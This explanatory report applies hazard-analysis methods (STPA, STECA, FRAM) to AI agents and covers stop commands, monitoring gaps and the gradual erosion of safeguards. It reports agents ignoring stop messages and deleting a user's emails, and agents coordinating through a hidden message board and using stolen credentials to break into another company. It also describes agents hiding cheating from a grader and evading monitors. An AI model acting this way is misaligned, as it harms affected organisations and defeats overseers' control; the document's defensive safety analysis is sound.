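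Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that she had to run to the computer. She ended the process there by hand. The public accounts all rely on what Yue reported, but some state the damage more firmly than others. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the entry listed in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says that it "reportedly tried" to delete them.

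The likely cause was context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the harness replaces older text with a summary. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue suspected her large inbox had triggered compaction, although she had not fully explained the failure. Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the instruction to wait was lost from the agent's memory. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the weeks of good behaviour provided no evidence that the instruction would survive it.

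Yue's stop messages relied on the same model and harness that had already failed to keep her first instruction, so they were not an independent layer. It is not known why they had no effect. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current batch of work, or the model may have received them and carried on. An effective stop command would bypass the model by ending the process or withdrawing the agent's access to the mailbox, and it would work from a phone. The agent's owner should test the command before connecting the agent to anything important.

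Yue's agent also needed a trip, because each deletion took effect immediately and the process safety time was close to zero. Huang, in a student essay for a Harvard research centre, argues that people usually approve an agent's operations one at a time, while harm comes from their combined effect. A log of 47 approvals may not show what that effect will be. A limit on total deletions would address this directly, and the mail server could enforce it regardless of what the agent remembered.

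### What a safe state is for an agent

A trip must leave an industrial process in a safe state. HSE distinguishes passive measures, such as cutting the power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which must keep working after the shutdown. Ending an agent's software process looks like a passive measure, and it may be enough for an agent that only reads documents.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can leave the task half done. Huang recounts that an AI coding tool at Amazon decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. If an automatic shutdown had stopped the tool between the two steps, customers would have had no environment until a person rebuilt it. Engineers can have the agent create the replacement before deleting the original, so that a stop at any point leaves something usable. Databases similarly group changes so that either all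 of them take effect or none do.

The agents in July also left behind things that could outlast their own processes. On 9 July, the agent that had started the main message board was running low on its computing allowance, so it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger allowance. The new agent then directed hundreds of others, so stopping the first agent after the handover would have changed little.

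The events of 12 July were close to an unplanned test of a partial shutdown. Many runs, including those of all eleven main coordinators, stopped together around 01:30, and Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued the attack into the next day. They had the board, the stolen credentials and the machine at Modal, and they did not need the coordinators. When Hugging Face locked them out, one agent thought the error message meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

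OpenAI's clean-up gives an idea of how much a shutdown has to cover. Responders removed accounts and running programs that the agents had created, wiped compromised machines and began to rebuild an entire cluster. Agents had also opened parts of OpenAI's internal systems to traffic from the internet. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still in use. Anything left behind can also help agents that had no part in the original activity. On 19 July, for example, a different model reused leftover key material.

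An agent is in a safe state only when no copy of it is running or due to restart and its credentials no longer work, including any it created or found. The accounts, programs and messages it left must also be unusable, its unfinished work must be in a known condition, and the organisations whose systems it reached must know that it did. Ending the agent's processes comes first because it is fastest, but investigators need a copy of what the agent left before anyone deletes it.

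### False trips and restarting

Automatic shutdowns will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs are dangerous, and a monitor detects 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. Staff will receive about 109 alarms, of which 100 are false. At 30 minutes each, checking them takes about 55 hours. If all the runs take place in one day, an alarm arrives every 13 minutes, and one person cannot keep up. Refinery operators receive alarms far faster during an alarm flood, but checking these alarms can require reading through an agent's reasoning, which refinery operators rarely have to do.

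Pausing every flagged run can still be the right policy. With 9 real alarms in 109, it is worthwhile if stopping a dangerous run prevents more than about 12 times as much harm as a pause causes. Pausing an evaluation for an hour wastes some of its developer's computing time, while an intrusion into another company can cost millions, so the case for automatic pauses in evaluations is strong. The case is weaker for agents that schedule hospital staff or keep a network running, because pausing them can itself cause harm. These agents need a fallback, such as a person or a simple program that can take over.

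The choice of signal matters as much as the policy. A forbidden outside connection or an unexpected administrator account has few innocent explanations, so an automatic stop triggered by either should rarely interrupt legitimate work. Signs that a monitor finds in the chain of thought are more ambiguous, so they are better left to a person to judge if there is time. OpenAI is also working on combining the two approaches by automatically ending an evaluation if on-call staff do not answer within a short period. That would protect against a missed page, but not against a decision like the one on 27 June.

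A false trip is much less disruptive if it freezes the run instead of ending it, because the agent's files and memory stay intact and it can continue from the same point. But freezing also makes it tempting to resume too soon. The US chemical rules treat startup after an emergency shutdown as a separate phase with its own written procedure. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the leaders responsible had not understood the role of the message board, so they could not have made its removal a condition of restarting. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began around 21:00 that day, and agents were on the internet about three hours later. After the intrusion, OpenAI began to approve restarts separately for each type of work, and even its lower-risk cyber evaluations did not resume automatically.

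## Analysing an agent's control structure for hazards before an incident

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders understood much of what agents were doing on the package server, but the run continued. Engineers can look for weaknesses like this before an agent runs. They ask who can give which commands, what those people need to know to act in time, and how each command could go wrong. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's accident model STAMP, organises these questions into four steps.

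In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents such as developers' safety frameworks and the system cards that accompany new models. They assumed that the company already had automated monitoring, human review of code, and sandboxes for some of its agents, and asked what could still go wrong. Most of the worked example below comes from their analysis.

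### Losses and hazards

The first step is to decide which losses are unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six: loss of intellectual property, breaches of the company's ethical standards or safety policies, damage to its reputation, lost revenue, legal violations, and loss of human control over its infrastructure or code. The last is the most specific to agents that work inside a company, and it can develop gradually, without a dramatic failure.

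All six are losses to the company. If the agent broke into another organisation's systems, the analysis would count only the effect on the company's reputation, revenue or legal position. Carlucci and colleagues chose this narrow view to keep the analysis manageable, and they treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good reason to include losses to others. Leveson and Thomas allow any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, so the example here adds a seventh, damage to another organisation's systems or data.

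Analysts then list the hazards that could lead to these losses. A hazard has to be a state that the system never needs to be in. An aircraft in flight can crash, but Leveson and Thomas point out that flight cannot be a hazard, or nobody would build aircraft. In the same way, write access to code is not a hazard for a coding agent, but write access that its task does not require is. Carlucci and colleagues identify eight hazards:

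- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- Its output enters the company's code or infrastructure without an effective independent check.
- People see critical monitoring data only after automated components have filtered it.
- The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- The agent has a task beyond what the company has validated it for.
- The agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.
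- The agent has influenced the criteria, tools or data that people use to judge its safety.
- The company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

The seventh loss requires a ninth hazard: an agent can reach outside systems without anyone at the company observing it. Nine is still within the limit of seven to ten hazards, which Leveson and Thomas recommend because analysts easily overlook gaps in a longer list.

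The analyst rewrites each hazard as a safety constraint that rules it out. The first becomes "the agent may have only the permissions its current task requires". Carlucci and colleagues add two constraints in case this one fails. The company must detect excess permissions and revoke them before the agent uses them. If the agent has already used them and caused a loss, the company must also undo the changes, remove any accounts the agent created and revoke any credentials it derived. OpenAI's responders had to do much of this in July without such a list.

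### Who controls what

In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. Carlucci and colleagues' diagram has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The company's codebase is at the bottom. The engineer instructs the agent by chat, changes its permissions and can stop it. The oversight team can also stop it, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent is itself a controller because it writes code and runs shell commands.

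The diagram shows who has the authority to give commands and does not imply that anyone will obey them. Leveson and Thomas give the example of pilots, who may disregard an instruction from air traffic control if the safety of the flight requires it. This makes the method suitable for an AI agent, because the analyst can place the agent below the engineer without assuming it will obey.

Every controller acts on a process model, its beliefs about the thing it controls. Analysts can work out what feedback a controller needs by asking what it must believe correctly. To stop the right agent in time, the oversight team must know which instances (running copies) of the agent exist, what each is doing, and whether an earlier stop command worked. It therefore needs an up-to-date list of instances, alerts about their behaviour, and confirmation from the computing cluster that a process has ended. Confirmation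 is easy to overlook. In July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's family while one version was still in use.

The engineer and the oversight team can each stop the agent without asking the other. This saves time in an emergency, but each may assume the other will act. Carlucci and colleagues list this diffusion of responsibility as one cause of a missing stop command.

### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

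The third step is to check whether each command in the diagram could create a hazard if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. The table does this for the oversight team's command "stop this instance". The first three cases follow Carlucci and colleagues, with some detail added, and the constraints in the last column are illustrations.

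| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The team does not stop an instance that is producing harmful output | The team must stop any instance that contacts a system outside its task |
| Given | The team stops an instance that is working normally, halfway through replacing a database | A stop at any point must leave a usable database |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The team stops the instance only after it has produced harmful output | The stop must take effect before other systems can use the output |
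| Too long or too short | Does not apply to a single stop command; a temporary suspension could end before anyone has found the cause | A named person must approve the restart |

The context in the middle column is essential because it determines whether a stop command is safe. Leveson and Thomas want every entry to state the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazards that can result. A reviewer can then trace each entry back to a loss, and an analyst with little time can work on the entries that lead to the worst losses.

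Carlucci and colleagues examined seven commands in this way and found 22 unsafe control actions. They left the last type blank for all seven, since it applies only to commands that continue over time. For an AI company, a pause is often more realistic than a permanent stop, and how long the pause lasts matters a great deal. OpenAI's pause in its cyber evaluations in early July, for example, ended too soon.

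### Why a stop comes too late

In the fourth step, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or why a correct command might fail. Beginners often get stuck here. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, therefore proposes a more formal procedure that guides them and helps reviewers to find gaps. Carlucci and colleagues use his four questions, which the following list applies to a harmful coding agent that the oversight team fails to stop in time:

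1. Could the team have correct information and still act wrongly? It may see that it must stop the agent but lose time obtaining approval.
2. Could its information be missing, late or wrong? An alert may wait in a queue, get lost, or disappear among hundreds of routine messages.
3. Could the team give the right command without anything carrying it out? The connection may be broken, or the agent may have to cooperate in its own shutdown.
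4. Could the agent's process receive the command without the harm ending? Automated systems may already have copied the harmful code, or programs that the agent started may keep running.

Carlucci and colleagues emphasise two causes of the late stop command: procedural delay and missing or delayed feedback. Neither requires a component to break. The monitor may detect the problem as designed, and the stop command may work when sent, but it is sent too long after the detection.

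These scenarios match several events from 2026. Summer Yue relied on her email agent to stop itself when she messaged it, as in the third question. The leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI never learned how important the message board was, which fits the second question. The decision of 27 June fits the first. STPA cannot explain that decision, but it would have required somebody to consider beforehand that such a decision might be made.

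The fourth step produces a requirement, for example that a stop command must take effect before harmful code can spread. STPA does not provide the time limit in minutes, so engineers have to calculate the process safety time separately.

### Reading safety frameworks for gaps

Outsiders rarely know enough about an AI company to draw its real control structure, but they can check whether its public documents describe a complete one. Carlucci and colleagues did this with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which C. H. Fleming set out in a 2015 thesis for systems still at the concept stage. The method starts from a concept of operations, a document that describes who will control a system, what authority they will have and what feedback they will act on.

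AI developers do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with system cards, risk reports and laws. They first turned this text into a table of 21 control relationships, each listing a controller, its action, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. Where the sources lacked information, they recorded a gap rather than guessing. They then compared the requirements that followed from the table with outside research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and classified each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

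The first pass produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents cover technical controls such as sandboxes, monitoring and code review in some detail. Here the open questions are mostly about quantities, for instance whether a delay of 30 minutes before human review is short enough for the speed at which agents act. The documents are much less specific about who is in charge. Four tasks have no named owner:

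- maintaining the rules on which internal resources an agent may use;
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and preparing quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

California's SB 53 requires the risk assessments and the incident reports, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them. The documents also name the mechanisms that enforce rules, such as a filter for the agent's commands, but not who writes those rules. A filter can work as designed and still let through a command that should never have been on its list of allowed commands.

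Carlucci and colleagues also find that an executive-level safety officer may authorise a model's temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody has the corresponding authority to reduce deployment. However, their table also gives the officer decisions that can restrict the scope of deployment. Specifically, nobody is assigned the power to pause a model already in use when confidence in it falls, which is the more urgent power during an incident.

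Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have someone in a role even if its public documents don't name them. The composite may also be more complete than any real company's control structure, because one developer's document can fill a gap in another's. STECA is therefore most useful for deciding what to ask a developer. For example, a company can say who could pause a model tonight, and how that person would learn that they should, without revealing security details.

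### Stolen code and notes between tasks

Mylius had already analysed an agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He took the scenario from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and he also goes through it in a short talk, *STPA & AI Control* (2025). His control structure is more detailed than Carlucci and colleagues'. It includes a weaker but trusted model that monitors the agent, a second copy of the agent that also monitors it, a human auditor, and software meant to erase the agent's memory between tasks.

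Mylius lists six losses and 18 hazards, and works out the causes of four unsafe control actions. One of these actions is a delayed shutdown after an attempt to steal code. The security team detects the attempt but gives in to pressure to finish important research. It believes closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. Testing the stop command would not reveal any of these causes.

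In another of Mylius's examples, the agent uses ordinary file storage to keep information that the memory reset was meant to erase. He gives three causes: nobody looks for patterns of small, frequent changes to files, the agent's permissions are too broad, and the designers assumed that it would use the storage only for its task. Much the same conditions, with a package server instead of file storage, made the message board at OpenAI possible a year later.

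Mylius's example differs in that the agent hides its notes as part of a planned theft, whereas agents at OpenAI openly asked each other for a missing file. An analyst can find this hazard without settling what an agent wants, by asking what else the agent could do with permission to write. The resemblance is encouraging, but it is not a test of STPA, because Mylius chose the four examples to show a range of causes and did not examine any company's actual systems.

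The closest thing to operational evidence is a pilot at Google, cited by Mylius, that did not involve AI agents. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, using STPA to study the reliability of a Google service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a small effort, although the estimate depends on judging what would have happened otherwise, and John Thomas, who helped write the STPA handbook, co-wrote the published account.

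Mylius recommends a similar pilot at an AI company, in which one or two people analyse a single threat, record the cost and compare their findings with those of the company's existing methods. After an incident, investigators can also reuse the diagrams in CAST, a related method for finding causes.

### From hazards to rules that software can enforce

A requirement such as "the agent must not disclose private information" is of little use if it relies only on the agent's own interpretation. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA to derive rules that a separate program can check before each action.

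Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting as agreed but mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. Each tool works correctly, and no attacker is involved.

Doshi and colleagues start with what each person values. The user wants privacy, and the other participants want to hear about changes promptly, so the losses to prevent are a leak of private information and a late notice. They state a requirement for each loss in ordinary language, then turn it into a precise rule. The first rule makes the details of an event private from anyone not attending it, and forbids emails containing information that is private from the recipient. The second requires the agent to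 send one email to every participant immediately after each change to an event.

The checking program would block forbidden actions, enforce required ones, allow safe ones and prompt the user to confirm the rest. People would then have fewer actions to confirm, which matters because they stop reading confirmation requests that appear too often. For a coding agent, a useful rule might block any upload to a public repository after the agent has read a private one. Doshi and colleagues cite a case in which an agent on GitHub leaked private data this way.

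Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in formal logic. Alloy's software searches all possible sequences of actions up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and inform the participants. This shows that the two rules are compatible and prevent the leak within the model. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent.

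In practice, much will depend on the labels that specify which data is private and whether a tool can read, write or execute. Someone might reasonably have labelled OpenAI's package server "read-only", and a rule based on that label would not have stopped the first notes. Shell access is even harder to label, because it lets a single tool do almost anything. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks for a similar reason: it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

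### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP on the same agent

Analysts could also use three older methods to examine the coding agent and its stop command. To build a fault tree, they start with one unwanted event and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), they go through the components one by one and work out how each can fail and what would follow. In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), they apply guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each part of a process to find deviations from what the designers intended.

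| Method | A likely finding about the stop command | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The agent keeps running if the stop service fails or the scheduler restarts the job | A slow decision by staff is hard to describe as a failure with a known probability |
| FMEA | The stop service loses its connection, or the log server runs out of space | The agent may cause harm without any failure to list |
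| HAZOP | The command arrives late or reaches the wrong instance | The intended behaviour of an agent is often unclear |
| STPA | The oversight team lacks the information or authority to send the command in time | The result gives no probability |

Critics of the older methods object to their assumptions. Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can analyse parts separately only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system and there are no feedback loops between parts. A coding agent meets neither condition, because the result of each action becomes part of the input for the next. Probabilities also require failures to be random, and Leveson and Thomas say that neither software nor people fail randomly. Carlucci and colleagues add that HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose and is not meant for situations where something works against the controls.

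Most of the equipment around an agent, however, is ordinary equipment that can break down, such as stop services, credential stores and log servers. FMEA is a good way to find out how it fails. A fault tree can show that the stop command and the network block both depend on the same administrator account. It can also combine measured failure rates into an overall probability, which STPA cannot do.

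STPA's advantage in finding hazards is also less certain than its supporters claim. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. In some cases there had been an accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA found its cause. These claims come from the method's developers, who cite presentations at their own workshops for some of the comparisons. For AI agents, neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues tried the older methods on the systems they analysed with STPA. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found the causes he found, and a HAZOP team that applied the word "late" to the stop command would probably have found the late stop too.

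The older methods also have a practical advantage because many engineers and regulators already know them. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, lists FMEA and HAZOP as suitable for identifying hazards. An AI company could sensibly use STPA first, to find which commands and information matter most, and then apply FMEA and fault trees to the equipment that carries them.

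### What depends on the analyst

Two competent teams can produce different results with STPA. Carlucci and colleagues consider this normal for a qualitative method, since analysts must decide where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which losses matter. In STPA, analysts record these decisions so that others can challenge them.

The paper's own analysis links the late stop command to mismatched safeguards, excessive permissions and unchecked output, but not to the hazard that seems the closest match, which is that the agent works faster than its overseers can intervene. If a company set its priorities by counting the links to each hazard, it would underestimate the importance of speed.

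A component missing from the diagram is more serious than a missing link. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately drew a simple control structure with a single coding agent and no supporting services. Analysts who applied this structure to OpenAI's evaluations could carefully complete all four steps of the method without considering a package server or messages between agents. The method would lead them to consider a message board only if they drew at least two agents and every service that an agent can write to.

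Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their findings. They condensed about 250 loss scenarios into 35 types, and they argue that estimating probabilities from public information would give a false impression of precision. They are right about the data, but a company still has to decide what to fix first. It can start with the scenarios that lead to the worst losses and then, where it has its own records, estimate how often the relevant barriers fail.

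Finally, public documents describe how a company intends to work. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's March 2026 statement that it monitored about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in research runs, which OpenAI monitored much less. The statement could be accurate and still mislead an analyst who assumed it covered all the company's agents. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of the hazards they identified occurs in practice, and they advise developers to check each one against their real systems.

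### Language models as hazard analysts

Automating the analysis is attractive because it takes so much work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Their figures show a constant 16 scenarios per control action, not the exponential growth they warn of. That is still a lot of work for a company that has hundreds of commands and changes its agents every month.

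Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave the first two steps to engineers, then give the diagram, losses and hazards to a language model, which proposes unsafe control actions and loss scenarios for an engineer to accept or reject. Two earlier studies they cite, which used older models, found that at most about half of such proposals were correct. They report high accuracy for their own system but tested it on a case from the STPA handbook, which is public, so the model may have learned the case in training.

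Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to write their 250 loss scenarios and a separate model instance to sort them into types. They checked the scenarios but warn that the models may have influenced which possibilities they considered, and they call the result a set of candidates, not a complete list. A reviewer can reject a bad scenario fairly easily but will find it much harder to notice one that the model never proposed.

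In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) treat the analysis software as a system with its own hazards. The software can cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a constraint too vague to test, or leave no record of which model produced which result. They applied STPA to such software and derived 29 principles for it. Their program creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination does not apply, so it cannot skip a type of error by accident.

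In a test with 20 adversarial cases, principles governing the analysis itself raised the average safety score by 79%, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. But models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so an engineer cannot judge completeness from the length of a list. When the program first compared the results of different models, it reported total disagreement only because the models had given the same controllers different names. An apparent jump in coverage in an early result disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test under fixed conditions.

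The choice of model matters too. When Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse the tool's own design, two advanced models recovered all eight principles for managing the tool, such as keeping an audit log, while a weaker pair recovered only three. An AI developer might therefore want to use its newest model, but if that model is also the agent under analysis, it would help set the criteria for judging its own safety. Carlucci and colleagues include this conflict in their list of eight hazards. Using another company's model would reduce the conflict, although different models often make similar mistakes. People who know how the system is configured should still draw the control structure, because a model can fill every slot and still miss a server that is not in the diagram.

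## How safeguards weaken through ordinary work

A hazard analysis describes a company's safeguards at the time of the analysis, but people keep changing them afterwards. A manager grants an agent extra access so that it can finish a job, or an engineer switches off an alarm that has never found a problem. Each change may be reasonable, but together they can leave the company with much less protection than its documents describe.

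### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, killing 193 people. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, traces the accident to people in different departments and companies, each trying to work more cheaply. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Time pressure, standing orders and the design of the berths had changed how crews docked it. The people making these decisions could not easily see what the others had done, and a single ordinary act was then enough to start the accident.

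Rasmussen draws the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. The company goes out of business if work crosses the first, staff have an unacceptable workload if it crosses the second, and an accident can happen if it crosses the third. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures move work towards the third boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures only while they continue.

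Having several layers of protection makes this drift harder to notice, because nothing visible happens when one layer is disabled. Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a broad credential because the sandbox will contain the agent. The infrastructure team loosens the sandbox because a monitor reads every command, and the monitoring team drops some checks because they believe the agent's credential is narrow. All three now rely on a layer that someone else has weakened.

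Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins will solve the problem, since people tend to use them up. He recommends making the boundary visible and giving people a chance to learn how to work near it. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This result supports the logic of his account but cannot show how often real companies drift.

### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

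The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why people may see nothing wrong while the pressures Rasmussen describes push their organisation towards an accident. Her main case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they added a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

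Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how engineers came to discount the warnings. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, they thought they had fixed the fault. They did not expect the most unusual damage to happen again, and some damage became so frequent that it seemed to confirm their predictions. NASA treated foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank in much the same way until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

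Everyone at NASA knew about both problems, and staff believed that following all the rules had made the flights safe. The formal review before each launch was open to all and deliberately adversarial, but the senior officials in it relied on the project engineers' own analysis, so they approved what the engineers had already accepted.

Alerts about AI agents could become routine in the same way. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board, and nobody noticed any serious harm over the following month. It is unknown whether this influenced the 27 June decision to let the run continue, but an investigator should ask. A weakness of both theories is that they are based on organisations that had accidents, with little evidence from those that tolerated similar anomalies without one.

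### How FRAM describes everyday variation

Analysts can look for such processes in advance with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book. They use it to examine whether normal variation could cause harm even if every control works as designed, whereas STPA is a method for finding how a command could be unsafe.

Analysts first list the activities, called functions, that make up the work, and describe each one by up to six aspects. The table shows this for the review of a pull request, a proposed change to a company's code.

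| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it transforms | The pull request |
| Output | The result | A decision to accept or reject the change |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The automated tests have passed |
| Resource | What it uses | The reviewer's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The company's review rules |
| Time | When it must happen | The release deadline |

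Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as a different aspect of the other. Analysts consider how each output varies in precision and timing, then trace the effects through the couplings. A slightly vague task description, a rushed review and a late warning may each be acceptable alone, but they can reinforce one another if they coincide. This is the "resonance" in the method's name.

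### A coding agent in six functions

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the same generic AI company as in their other analyses. Their model has four functions that vary during a task and two that provide its background.

| Function | Main outputs | How the outputs can vary |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uses the agent to build software | Task description, approvals, pull request | Clear or vague instructions; careful or automatic approvals |
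| The agent writes and runs code | Code, explanation, logs | Correct code, or subtle security flaws with a plausible explanation |
| Automated tests and a human reviewer check the change | Code in the company's codebase | Thorough or superficial review |
| Software and analysts monitor the agent | Risk score | Missed problems, false alarms or late scores |
| Platform engineers provide infrastructure | Computing power, network access, logging | Stable during a single task |
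| Managers and safety staff set policies | Agent instructions, permissions, review rules, alert thresholds | Stable during a single task, but can drift over months |

The review depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules and the monitor's risk score. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that runs after a session ends, so the score may arrive after the code is in use. Carlucci and colleagues derive four patterns from this model.

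Permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never found a real problem, and review rules stay the same while the number of changes grows. These adjustments respond to the same pressures, so they tend to weaken every safeguard at once and create a common cause of failure.

A model upgrade can also make the monitors outdated immediately, even though no safeguard has changed. Engineers set the monitors up for the old model's behaviour, and the new model may act in ways the monitors do not detect.

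Agent-written code also gradually becomes the baseline for review. The agent reads the existing code before each task and then adds to it. Over months, the tests and documentation increasingly reflect the agent's judgement, so if it systematically overlooks a type of error, the tests may eventually fail to catch it too.

In the last pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before its code. The reviewer may then check whether the code does what the agent says without asking whether the agent should have done it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this anchoring affects even careful reviewers who are not under time pressure.

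These patterns come from public documents, not from observation, although FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it. The model also leaves out reviewers' time, treating it as always available, although the account of drift depends on reviewers having too little of it.

FRAM normally assumes that machines vary little. Carlucci and colleagues had to make an exception for the agent, because its output varies as much as a person's but at machine speed. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader, so an analyst of those evaluations would also need adversarial tests.

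### Review load and approval fatigue

The best field evidence of safeguards weakening comes from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

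This is a good example of drift because the company had not set out to reduce human review. The effect on quality is less clear. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but such measures can miss security flaws and problems that develop slowly. NASA's long run of successful flights likewise did not rule out a serious problem.

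*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) similarly finds no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, although some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. AI reviewers may not adequately replace human ones. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects accepted 45% of the changes that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. Part of the gap may arise because maintainers give less attention to changes they care less about.

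People also approve individual commands while an agent works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users of its coding agent stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. In a more direct test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

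These testers failed more than 8 times in 10, far above the 1 in 10 that HSE usually assumes for operators. They had less to lose because they were not working on their own code. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Having little at stake is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since that was true from the start.

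Users are also adding exceptions to the agent's permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are so broad that they allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

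Only one case shows the effect of model upgrades, and its public description is general. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, then restored limited access. This fits the pattern of tests falling behind the model, but people noticed in time to respond.

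The conditions also exist for agent-written code to become the baseline. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90%, but nobody has yet shown that tests at such a company inherit an agent's mistakes.

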